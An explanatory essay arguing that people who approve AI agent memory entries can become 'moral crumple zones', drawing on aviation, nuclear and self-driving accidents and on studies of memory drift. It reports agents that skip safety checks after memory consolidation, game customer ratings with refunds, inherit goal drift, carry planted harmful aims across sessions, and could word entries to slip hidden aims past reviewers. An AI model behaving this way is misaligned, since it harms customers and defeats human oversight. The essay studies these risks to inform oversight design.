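# Human reviewers of AI agent memory as moral crumple zones

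## What is a moral crumple zone, and when does one form?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term for people such as pilots and plant operators, who work with highly automated systems. People who approve what an AI agent remembers may now be in the same position.

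An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks of many steps by using other software to do things like read files, send messages and place orders. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and some organisations require a person to approve each note before it is stored. In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital's purchasing agent finishes a week's work and proposes a note saying that the finance department wants fewer suppliers. A clerk reads the note, finds nothing wrong with it and clicks approve. The agent reads the note at the start of every later session and moves order after order to the largest supplier. Eight months later, that supplier fails to deliver and a ward runs out of dressings. The hospital's inquiry finds the note, the date of approval and the clerk's name. Did the clerk have any real control over what the agent went on to pursue,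 or did the approval mainly give the inquiry someone to name?

Agent memory is information that an AI agent stores and can read in later sessions. A memory write is an addition, change, merger or deletion in that store. The memory reviewer is the person who must approve or reject a memory write, and the approval gate is the step that holds the write back until the reviewer decides. The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the hospital. The user gives the agent its tasks, and in many settings is also the memory reviewer.

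Blame, moral responsibility and legal liability are different things. People blame someone when they hold that person at fault, whether in a newspaper or in conversation at work. Moral responsibility concerns whether the person deserves the blame, which depends mostly on what they knew and could have done. Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay damages or punish them, and the law can place it on a company that nobody thinks behaved badly. In the hospital case, the local paper might blame the clerk, a careful observer might think the clerk deserved little of that blame, and a court might order the hospital to pay damages.

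### The metaphor

Elish introduced the idea in a preprint, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016). The journal article of the same name (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human responsible for an automated system's behaviour when that human had only limited control over it. The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which is designed to collapse in a collision to absorb the force and protect the driver. In the systems Elish studies, the human instead protects the technology's reputation by taking the moral and legal blame for its failure.

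Elish allows that a moral crumple zone can form by accident or on purpose. A deployer that sets up an approval gate in good faith could still create one, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Elish also wants the term to mean more than "scapegoat". She makes the structural claim that, because people treat the technology as faultless, the operator is the only part of the system left that could have failed.

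The person doesn't have to be an employee, either. Carscoops, a car news site, recounts an essay in *The Atlantic* by a Tesla owner named Krikorian, whose car swerved into a concrete wall while its supervised self-driving software was steering. He used Elish's term to describe his own position.

Her evidence comes from accidents and press coverage of them, and none of it concerns agent memory. The people in these cases were mostly running or watching a machine in real time, and nobody was approving stored text.

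### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partially melted down three months after it began commercial operation. A reactor of this type has two water circuits. Primary water absorbs heat from the core, and secondary water carries that heat off as steam to drive a turbine. Both have to keep moving or the core overheats.

At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe in the secondary circuit accidentally cut off the whole flow. At first the automatic systems coped well, shutting down the reactor and the turbine and, within seconds, starting auxiliary pumps. Then a relief valve that had opened as designed to let off pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The pipes meant to supply more water couldn't, because someone had left valves shut after a routine test two days earlier.

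The operators in the control room could see very little of this. No indicator showed the position of the shut valves. The operators had to infer the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank from a different tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. With alarms going off all around them, they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the auxiliary pumps that were still running. Their inference was understandable given their instruments. The core lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

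Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the nuclear regulator's findings opened with how operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and left the poor design of control rooms to the end. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that much had gone wrong before that night's shift began. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen to keep the reactor running, and the workers who tested the valves followed instructions that cut corners to save time and money.

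### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris and crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, which is fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer that moves the control surfaces. In the usual mode, Normal Law, the computer overrides any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply and lose their lift. If a sensor reading goes missing, for example, the computer switches to Alternate Law, and the pilots fly without that protection.

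Ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without a credible speed, so the plane switched to Alternate Law and an alarm sounded. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on the stick. A synthetic voice said "STALL". The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, and Elish accepts that the crew should have had the knowledge and the time to do it, but the pilot kept pulling back. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at 10, but the angle reached 23 degrees and later 41.

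The controls and the stall warning made the mistake harder for the crew to find. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew. At 41 degrees the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

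France's accident investigators found a chain of causes that began with the frozen tubes and included the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN reported that the pilots had not known how to react, and mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew about icing in the A330's Pitot tubes and had started to replace them. The tubes on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

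Elish also makes an argument about certification that applies to other fields. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the human pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself leads to an accident, the autopilot has still met its specification, so the pilot is the only component that can be said to have malfunctioned. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as computers took over more of the flying.

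The French courts have slowly moved in the other direction. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019. A trial court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved those mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP reported in *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that the pilots acted within. Each company must pay 225,000 euros, the maximum fine. The head of the victims' association said that the pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

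The conviction may be overturned, since both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus stresses the earlier dismissal and acquittal in its statement on the judgment, *AF447 Flight* (2026). The verdict also goes further than Elish's reading supports, since she thinks the crew could have saved the plane. Still, the case is a useful check on her concept because it shows that blame placed on an operator in early news coverage can later shift to others. Here that happened seventeen years after the crash that killed the pilots.

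### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict her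 path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then began a one-second pause that Uber had built in because it feared false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the car neither braked hard nor alerted the driver. The first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

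Over the trip, Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But the investigators wrote that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos that could have shown a driver using a phone.

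The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and neglect of automation complacency (the tendency of people who supervise reliable machines to pay less attention) as contributing factors. The consultant Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking inexplicable. He reads the board's own analysis as showing that dozens of uneventful runs make a loss of vigilance inevitable, which would make the driver's lapse a poor candidate for the main cause. His objection is stronger against the ranking than against the finding that Vasquez could have reacted in time.

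Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, but not Uber. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the file to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019) and sent the case back for a decision on other charges. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber's design choices were unimportant or found no crime that fitted them. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the *Arizona State Law Journal*'s site, reports that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

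The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the two sides never agreed on what she had been looking at. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read a staff messaging program on her work phone. One of her lawyers told the judge that Uber should share the blame, and the prosecutor answered that the driver "had one job and one job only".

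### The counterexample: Therac-25

Elish offers a contrasting case, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. In six known accidents, it gave patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed an incorrect series of commands very quickly, the machine released radiation but showed an error message indicating that the patient had received none. The technician would then repeat the treatment, and the patient would receive another dose.

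News coverage blamed the computer, though operator error would have been an easy explanation because human operators had delivered every one of those doses and had typed the wrong commands. A 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake". Investigators proved a software fault, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits.

The manufacturer took the blame, but others had also made mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI companies could learn from industrial disasters, cites the same machine as an example of overconfidence in a design and of poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, which led people to discount the early incidents. Even in Elish's counterexample, then, the public story simplified the causes, though it did not blame the person at the keyboard.

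### Three conditions

From the contrast Elish draws out what favours a moral crumple zone.

A moral crumple zone tends to form right after a highly publicized accident, when reporters need an explanation and investigators do not yet have one. By contrast, the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had spent months on their inquiry and had already found the manufacturer at fault.

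What the operator could know and do also matters. The Therac-25 technicians could learn that something was wrong only from patients who reported pain. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew that the plant was malfunctioning but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The Air France pilots had enough information to recover, but their training and cockpit left them poorly prepared to use it. At Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight, an outsider could point to a moment when the operators might have intervened and did not. Headlines seldom cover how much of a chance they really had.

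Elish's third contrast is whether the machine worked as designed. The Therac-25 did not. In the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the automation largely behaved as designed when a mechanical part failed. People can blame a proven software bug, but when the software has met its specification, they look for fault in the nearest human instead. This situation is common if Kroll and colleagues are right that accidents can occur when every component of a system works as intended.

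The Tempe crash fits all three. News sites looped the dashboard and cabin footage within days. The cabin footage showed the driver looking down when she might have braked. Although the software had misclassified Herzberg, the car suppressed emergency braking, as Uber had designed it to.

Elish's list of conditions is only suggestive. It rests on a few famous accidents that she chose because they illustrate the point, and the Therac-25 differs from the others on every condition, so the comparison cannot show which condition determines whether operators are blamed. Perhaps a proven software bug would have protected the technicians even if the story had broken on the first day. The closest example to an approval gate in her article is Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by touching the turn signal. Those drivers would see the road, and the lane change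 would follow immediately. A memory reviewer reads a sentence months before anything goes wrong, so we need to examine separately whether the conditions apply.

### What Elish does not claim

She accepts that operators can be at fault. She writes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island without doubt led to the accident and made it worse. Her complaint is that people focus too much on the last human action and lose sight of the managers, designers and regulators who created the conditions for it. So a memory reviewer who carelessly approved a harmful note could still be a moral crumple zone, depending on how much the reviewer could have changed.

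She doesn't think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone, and the article includes the Therac-25 as a counterexample. She is not against automation, which she notes has made flying much safer. She also thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. But in practice, "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

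She studies how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. Perceived blame and legal liability can differ, as the long French proceedings over Flight 447 show. But she suspects that perceptions influence the law through press accounts and official accident reports. She also warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

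## How does an approved memory entry become an entrenched goal?

A hypothetical wholesaler buys machine parts for its customers and leaves most of the ordering to an AI agent. In March, several shipments arrive late and customers complain. The agent proposes a memory entry: "Late deliveries cause complaints, so favour speed." The company's memory reviewer, who works in operations, reads the entry and approves it because the observation is true and the advice is reasonable.

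By August the agent is skipping checks on new suppliers whenever a check would delay an order, a policy no one at the company chose. The agent has acquired an entrenched goal, an aim that stored entries keep reviving across sessions and that is hard to trace or remove. The wholesaler's agent wasn't hiding any aim when it wrote the entry, which was a fair summary of a bad month. The problem came from later steps that the reviewer never saw. An agent with hidden aims could, however, word an entry so that it looks harmless.

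### The approval gate

A language model doesn't carry notes from one session to the next by itself, so other software has to store the text and give it back to the model. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) sets out a common format for that software, with an optional approval gate. The format has five operations: remember (add an entry), recall (search for entries), forget (delete them), merge (collapse duplicates into one) and expire (delete, archive or demote old entries by rule).

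An agent proposes a memory entry by sending the text, a label for the kind of memory and, optionally, a source and a confidence score. If the agent gives no score, the software records 1.0, the maximum. The software compares the proposed entry with those already stored and produces a structured diff, a list of what the write would change. The reviewer gets the diff, the agent's original request and sometimes a short explanation. Until she decides, a marker in the database hides the entry from every search. She can approve it, reject it, merge it into an existing entry, or delete an older entry that it replaces. The software logs her name, the time and the decision.

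The diff covers only the memory store. If the wholesaler keeps its rule about checking suppliers in a purchasing manual, the diff shows the reviewer the new "favour speed" line but not the rule it might one day conflict with.

Some writes never reach a reviewer, because a write needs approval only if it carries a flag or matches a policy rule. A deployer can also switch on a learning option. Once the reviewer has made N consistent decisions about a pattern, the software allows that pattern automatically and logs that it did so. With N set to ten, a reviewer who approves ten notes about deliveries might never see the eleventh. The risk depends on how broadly the software defines a pattern, since a note about delivery times and a note about skipping checks to save time could count as the same pattern.

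memorywire also has a background process that runs every 60 seconds by default. It scores recent entries by how new they are, how often they come up and how confident the agent was, and it writes the top ones into long-term memory. Each of these is a new write, so a reviewer sees it only if the deployer has arranged for that.

By default, recall and expire operations do not go through the gate. The reviewer therefore decides once whether an entry may be stored, and nobody checks whether it suits a particular task. An expiry rule could also remove an older entry that had limited the new one. Munirathinam has measured the software's speed and retrieval but has not yet studied people using the gate.

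### Hermes Agent, Augment and Anthropic's dreams

Several companies offer some form of memory review. Nous Research describes the memory settings of its personal agent, Hermes Agent, in *Persistent Memory*. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, announced its version in *How we built Memory Review* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains its consolidation feature in *Dreams*.

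| Product | Is review on by default? | What does the reviewer see? | What bypasses review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent (Nous Research) | No, although edits and deletions from its background review always wait | The full text of each short entry, either at once or in a queue | Skills, which have a separate switch |
| Memory Review (Augment Code) | The company does not specify | The drafted entry, inside the chat | The company does not specify |
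| Dreams (Anthropic) | The developer chooses | A complete new store, with the old one left intact | Entries that agents write during ordinary work |

Hermes Agent's `write_approval` setting is `false` by default, so the agent saves notes without asking. These include notes from a background review that runs after a turn and looks for lessons worth keeping. When the setting is on, every write to the two built-in memory files needs approval. In the terminal, the user sees each entry as it comes up. On messaging platforms and in scripts, writes go into a queue, and the user can approve them one at a time or all at once with `/memory approve all`.

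Hermes rejects a proposed edit if the entry changes while the edit is waiting for approval, so nobody approves a change to text they haven't seen. With the gate on, later mergers of entries need approval too, which makes this the tightest gate of the three. But the background review can turn a lesson about how to do a job into a "skill", a stored procedure, and skills have their own approval switch, which is also off by default. External memory providers, which have their own tools, can run alongside the built-in files.

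Before Augment introduced Memory Review, its agents saved memories automatically, and users could check them only by opening the raw file. Now a button marked "1 Pending Memory" appears in the summary of the agent's turn, and the user can approve, edit or discard the draft. The edit option is valuable in cases like the wholesaler's, where the reviewer could have added "but never skip supplier checks". Augment Code's changelog entry, *Agent Memory Review* (2025), describes the same steps and lists the editor versions that include them.

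On Anthropic's hosted service, agents save memory entries as they work, and most of the controls apply after an entry is saved. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can use a log to trace an entry to the agent and session it came from, and they can roll it back. They can also make a memory store read-only.

A dream is a separate job that reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions and then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds what Anthropic calls "new insights". The developer can use the new store or discard it, and can edit single entries in it, but there is no approval step for each entry. Review is also optional. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, said that dreaming could update memory automatically or let developers check the changes first.

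Someone who reviews a dream at least sees the consolidated text, unlike someone who approves only new notes. But she has to find one changed sentence in the whole memory store, and whether people can do that is a separate question.

### Repeated retrieval

An approved entry affects an agent only when the software retrieves it, which may happen very often. Hermes Agent loads all its built-in entries at the start of every session. memorywire returns up to five entries per query by default, but has no cut-off yet for irrelevant ones. When Munirathinam tried eight queries that no stored fact could answer, memorywire returned entries for all eight. A note about late deliveries could therefore be retrieved during an unrelated task.

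*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a saved note affects later answers. The researchers ran 1,600 tasks with each of sixteen models on two agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. In a first chat, a scripted user made a claim. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session, so the agent could carry the claim over only in notes it had chosen to write. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent saved this as a preferred method. When later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it advised the client to catalogue every item.

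Across all the models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note also gave the claim more authority than the user had. Since the agents chose what to save, part of the gap may come from claims they were already likely to accept. A test with one model suggests that saving also has its own effect, because a strong instruction not to save reduced failures to the level of runs with nothing saved.

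Newer models had much lower failure rates. On Hermes Agent, the rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for its successor, GPT-6-Sol. Even in the later generations, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate. No human reviewer took part in this experiment or the others on stored memory described here, so they provide evidence about the effects of stored entries, but not about how well people review them.

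Retrieval can also reinforce itself when an agent stores the results of its own actions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. The agent kept records of its actions and how customers had rated them, and every ten rounds the researchers tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, though nobody had given it that goal.

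That simulation used a single model. In a larger test, Shao and colleagues gave seven models hand-written records of past successes and failures in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, then-leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback even though it harmed the user or the company. Without the memories, none of the models did so. These models are now more than a year old, and the improvement Mao and colleagues found suggests current ones may do better.

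The wholesaler's agent could learn in the same way. Each fast order that arrives on time adds another record that supports speed. An order from a bad supplier may take months to cause a complaint, so the agent's records will support speed for a long time before they include any of the problems it causes.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the wholesaler's case. It used 105 work scenarios in which an agent had to choose the settings of a software tool. The agent's memory held harmless facts about the user's private life that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should have chosen to validate the data thoroughly, but the memory biased it towards a quick check.

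Across the eight models tested, such memories moved an average of 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These numbers don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from words shared by the memories and the tool settings. When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios to remove that overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

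### Consolidation and lost context

Consolidation is an automatic process that merges and rewrites stored entries. Developers use it because stores fill up with duplicates and outdated notes, and longer notes take more processing in every session. Hermes Agent's main memory file holds only 2,200 characters, or about 8 to 15 entries. When a new entry won't fit, the agent has to shorten or remove older ones first.

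Nous Research advises keeping memory entries compact, and its example of a bad, wordy entry begins with the date and the user's request. Leaving these out saves space, but a later reader would need them to judge how far the entry applies. They are part of the entry's provenance, the record of which session, source and agent it came from.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether consolidation preserves this kind of information. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, while in the other the same claim came from a source with no authority to decide the matter, such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion. They then ran all 49 combinations of seven consolidation methods and seven models.

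In 48 of them, some claims came out with more authority than their source justified. An assistant's suggestion could become a decision by the user, and a procedure from an outside document could become a standing rule. On average, this happened in 17.8% of the cases where the source lacked authority. The average would have been higher if consolidation had kept more of these claims. Only 26% survived, and about two-thirds of those had gained authority.

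Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories with the source removed, and the agents took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time. When the researchers ran the whole process from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9%, and it fell to zero when the software kept a label recording each entry's authority. This is good evidence that the missing source information caused the errors, at least in these tests.

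Repeated rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a piece of advice holds. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 drew lessons from correct solutions to visual puzzles and kept updating them. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% with no memory to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten.

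In another test, the researchers varied what the model could do to its notes. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote entries in place and 64.0% when it could add and delete entries but not edit them. Accuracy was highest, at 76.6%, when the software kept the raw records. One reason was that rewriting removed the conditions attached to a lesson, so the lesson seemed to apply to similar tasks where it didn't.

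These results are about solving puzzles, so applying them to goals is an extrapolation. Dabas and colleagues provide some support for it. They also tested three widely used memory frameworks and found that the frameworks often dropped the personal context of a preference and stored it as a general directive. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines goal drift as a shift away from an agent's original instructions because of biases that build up in its memory. It gives an illustration, not an experimental result, in which a mild preference gets stronger with each summary until the agent acts against what the user wanted.

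Merging memory entries can produce a meaning that none of them had alone. "Favour speed" is reasonable advice, and "Supplier checks delayed two orders in April" might be a plain fact, but together they suggest dropping the checks. A reviewer could approve the two entries on different days and never see them combined. *PerMIT* (2026), a proposal for securing agent memory, acknowledges that its software can combine separately approved values without a joint review, and that a change of task can make an approved value inappropriate.

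*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a better model would notice the mistake. In its experiments, agents ran a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit. Recent models held to that goal under pressure, but they often drifted from it when given the working history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. The comparison is imperfect because these agents inherited a history rather than a memory store.

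In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used stored memory and deliberately gave the first agent a harmful aim. They found that such an aim could persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

Anthropic lets several agents share one memory store, so a single approved entry may also influence agents whose work the reviewer knows nothing about. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists shared memory as one of three ways a model's goals might change after deployment.

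### The trust that approval adds

An agent's own conclusions should carry less weight than its instructions. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation, makes this point about coding agents by distinguishing conventions that a project's maintainers have approved from things the agent inferred while working. If the software stores both together without marking the difference, an inference can gain authority it shouldn't have.

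An approval gate can make this confusion worse, because it attaches a human approval to the agent's inference. The wholesaler's reviewer may have meant only that the note was accurate and worth keeping, not that it was an instruction, let alone one that overrides others. memorywire records whether she approved and an optional reason, but it has no separate field for the kind of approval. In the scheme that Zhan and colleagues use, a user's explicit endorsement is one of the things that can authorise a claim for later use. Software that followed such a scheme without checking what the reviewer had endorsed could treat "favour speed" as company policy.

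None of these experiments compared approved entries with unapproved ones, so the effect of approval itself is still a guess. But there is evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on the status it gives its memories. With a single instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, Shao and colleagues reduced their agents' average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Under memorywire's learning option, each approval also brings the software closer to no longer requesting approval for similar notes. This extra trust is part of the software's design and doesn't depend on how the model interprets anything.

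### What happened at the wholesaler

The wholesaler's gate covers only the new entries that its agent proposes. A consolidation process runs once a month. It reads the store and the records of past sessions, then rewrites entries without asking anyone. This is how the March note changed:

| Month | Text in the store | What the reviewer saw |
|---|---|---|
| March | "Late deliveries cause complaints, so favour speed." | She read and approved this sentence. |
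| May | "Prefer the fastest supplier." | Nothing. Consolidation removed the reason and turned the advice into a general preference. |
| July | "Speed outranks supplier checks." | Nothing. Consolidation combined the preference with session records in which checks had delayed orders. |

The sentence the reviewer approved did not mention supplier checks. Everything about them came later, and she never saw the session records or the new wording. A careful reader in March might have asked how far "favour speed" should go, but the note gave no reason to expect a conflict.

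In August a bottling company orders replacement seals from the wholesaler. The agent finds a new supplier that can ship the next day. The purchasing manual requires a check that the seals are safe for food equipment. The check would take four days, so the agent skips it and places the order. The seals fail, the bottling line shuts down, and the customer loses $400,000.

When the wholesaler investigates the order, it finds the July rule in the agent's memory with no reviewer's name attached. The March note has a name and an approval date, but unless the consolidation process recorded which entries it merged, the company can't easily establish how the note led to the rule.

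Removing the goal is difficult too. If the company deletes the March note, the July rule stays, because deleting a note does not delete the summaries made from it. If the company also deletes the July rule, the store still holds months of notes about fast orders that went well, and the next consolidation could turn those into a similar rule.

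## Can a reviewer catch the entries that matter?

A goal like the wholesaler's is hard to remove once it has spread through the memory store, so the company's best chance to stop it came in March, when the reviewer had the note in front of her. The evidence on how good that chance was includes two recent studies that had people judge agent memory directly. Most of the other evidence concerns people who approve an agent's commands, review its code, or read medical images alongside a computer's suggestions.

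### What careful reviewers found

The best evidence that human review adds something comes from *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026). The paper introduces GovMem, a set of rules for deciding which of an agent's observations should become memory. GovMem does not count observations that share a source, prompt or tool as independent support, because five agents that report the same thing may all have copied it from one outdated note. It also looks for evidence against the claim, then stores the candidate entry, rejects it or refers it to a person.

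To test the approach on outside material, the researchers extracted 361 candidate entries from public records of coding agents and selected 133 for human judgement. Of these, 11 had passed an automated verification gate, 72 already looked suspicious but would have been stored under an earlier version of the rules, and 50 were borderline. Two reviewers found none of the 133 safe to store automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the gate, and marked the other 19 for further review. The supposed verification was mostly routine test output, file listings, failed edits and the agents' own commentary on their debugging.

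These reviewers worked under good conditions. For each candidate, they had the claim, its intended scope, references to the records behind it, notes on whether the evidence was independent, and any evidence against it. They could call an entry safe only if it met a strict written standard. Each reviewer labelled all 133 candidates alone, and they then settled 55 disagreements by rechecking the cited evidence. Qi and colleagues do not report the reviewers' backgrounds or how long a decision took.

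A clerk at an approval gate usually has a list of changes to the store, a queue and no second reader. She also cannot mark an entry "needs review", because she is the one reviewing it. These limits matter because the two reviewers gave the same label to only 58.6% of the candidates, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48%. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate outright or refer it, so both were suspicious of the material, but one reviewer's verdict was still a poor guide to the other's.

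None of the 133 was worth storing, so a person who rejected everything unread would have matched the final result. A separate set of 120 candidates from the researchers' own project offers some reassurance, because human labellers judged about 56% of them fit to store. The researchers had also prepared an experiment on whether bad entries harm an agent's later decisions, but had not run it. The study therefore shows that careful people can recognise badly supported claims that an automated gate lets through, but it provides little evidence about well-supported entries that still lead to bad outcomes.

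Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, tested review during ordinary work. They had 132 people build two small web applications with a coding agent over about two hours. One group approved each memory entry and could see which entries the agent was using. For the second group, the agent saved entries automatically. The third group shared a text file with the agent. After each session, participants rated how closely the stored entries matched what they had wanted stored. The average rating was 88.0% in the group that approved entries, 77.6% with automatic saving and 66.2% with the shared file. The first group did far more checking and correcting but did not report a heavier workload.

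That is a good result for memory review, but the participants had an advantage that many reviewers lack. They were judging their own agent's notes on work they had just done, so they knew what the notes should contain. Nobody planted a harmful entry. The score also measures whether the store matches the person's wishes, so it would rate the wholesaler's review gate as perfect, because her reviewer wanted "favour speed" in the store.

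Before designing the system, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers about the memory tools they already used. Eleven rarely inspected individual entries, and ten checked memory only when results went wrong. One opened a memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

### True facts, unsupported entries

A reviewer can confirm every fact in an entry and still approve something false. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, treat a memory as a conclusion drawn from past conversations, and their method, DerivAudit, checks whether the conclusion follows. One of their examples is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." The conversations might establish the move and the job but not the reason for the move. In a real entry from their data, the software wrote that a woman was actively building a sports academy with the support of her social network.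 In the conversations, she hoped to start an academy one day and separately described her social network as supportive.

The hospital's note could have the same fault. Suppose the finance department complained in one session about the number of invoices it handles and asked for a list of suppliers in another. Neither of these facts would show that the department wants fewer suppliers.

The evidence attached to an entry is often incomplete, which limits how much it helps to show it to the reviewer. Liu and Zhao examined 400 entries that memory software had written from two collections of long conversations, with citations to particular passages. The cited passages were not enough to support the entry in 42.5% of cases in one collection and 51.0% in the other. By searching the earlier conversations, the researchers found support for about 60% of those entries, which left between 17% and 21%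 of all the entries unsupported. A reviewer who rejects every entry with inadequate citations will therefore throw out many sound ones. If she responds by giving such entries the benefit of the doubt, she'll approve the unsupported ones as well.

Liu and Zhao also asked three language models to decide which entries to admit. Depending on the model and how much history it received, the models admitted between 59% and about 90% of the unsupported entries. Plausible accompanying passages seem to cause much of the problem. In a controlled test, the models accepted 65% to 88% of false entries accompanied by related, true-sounding passages, but at most 10% when the researchers replaced those passages with irrelevant ones. More thorough checking can also make a model reject valid entries. When the researchers added four more correct details to the list of things to verify, one model's acceptance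 of valid entries fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, though another model's hardly changed.

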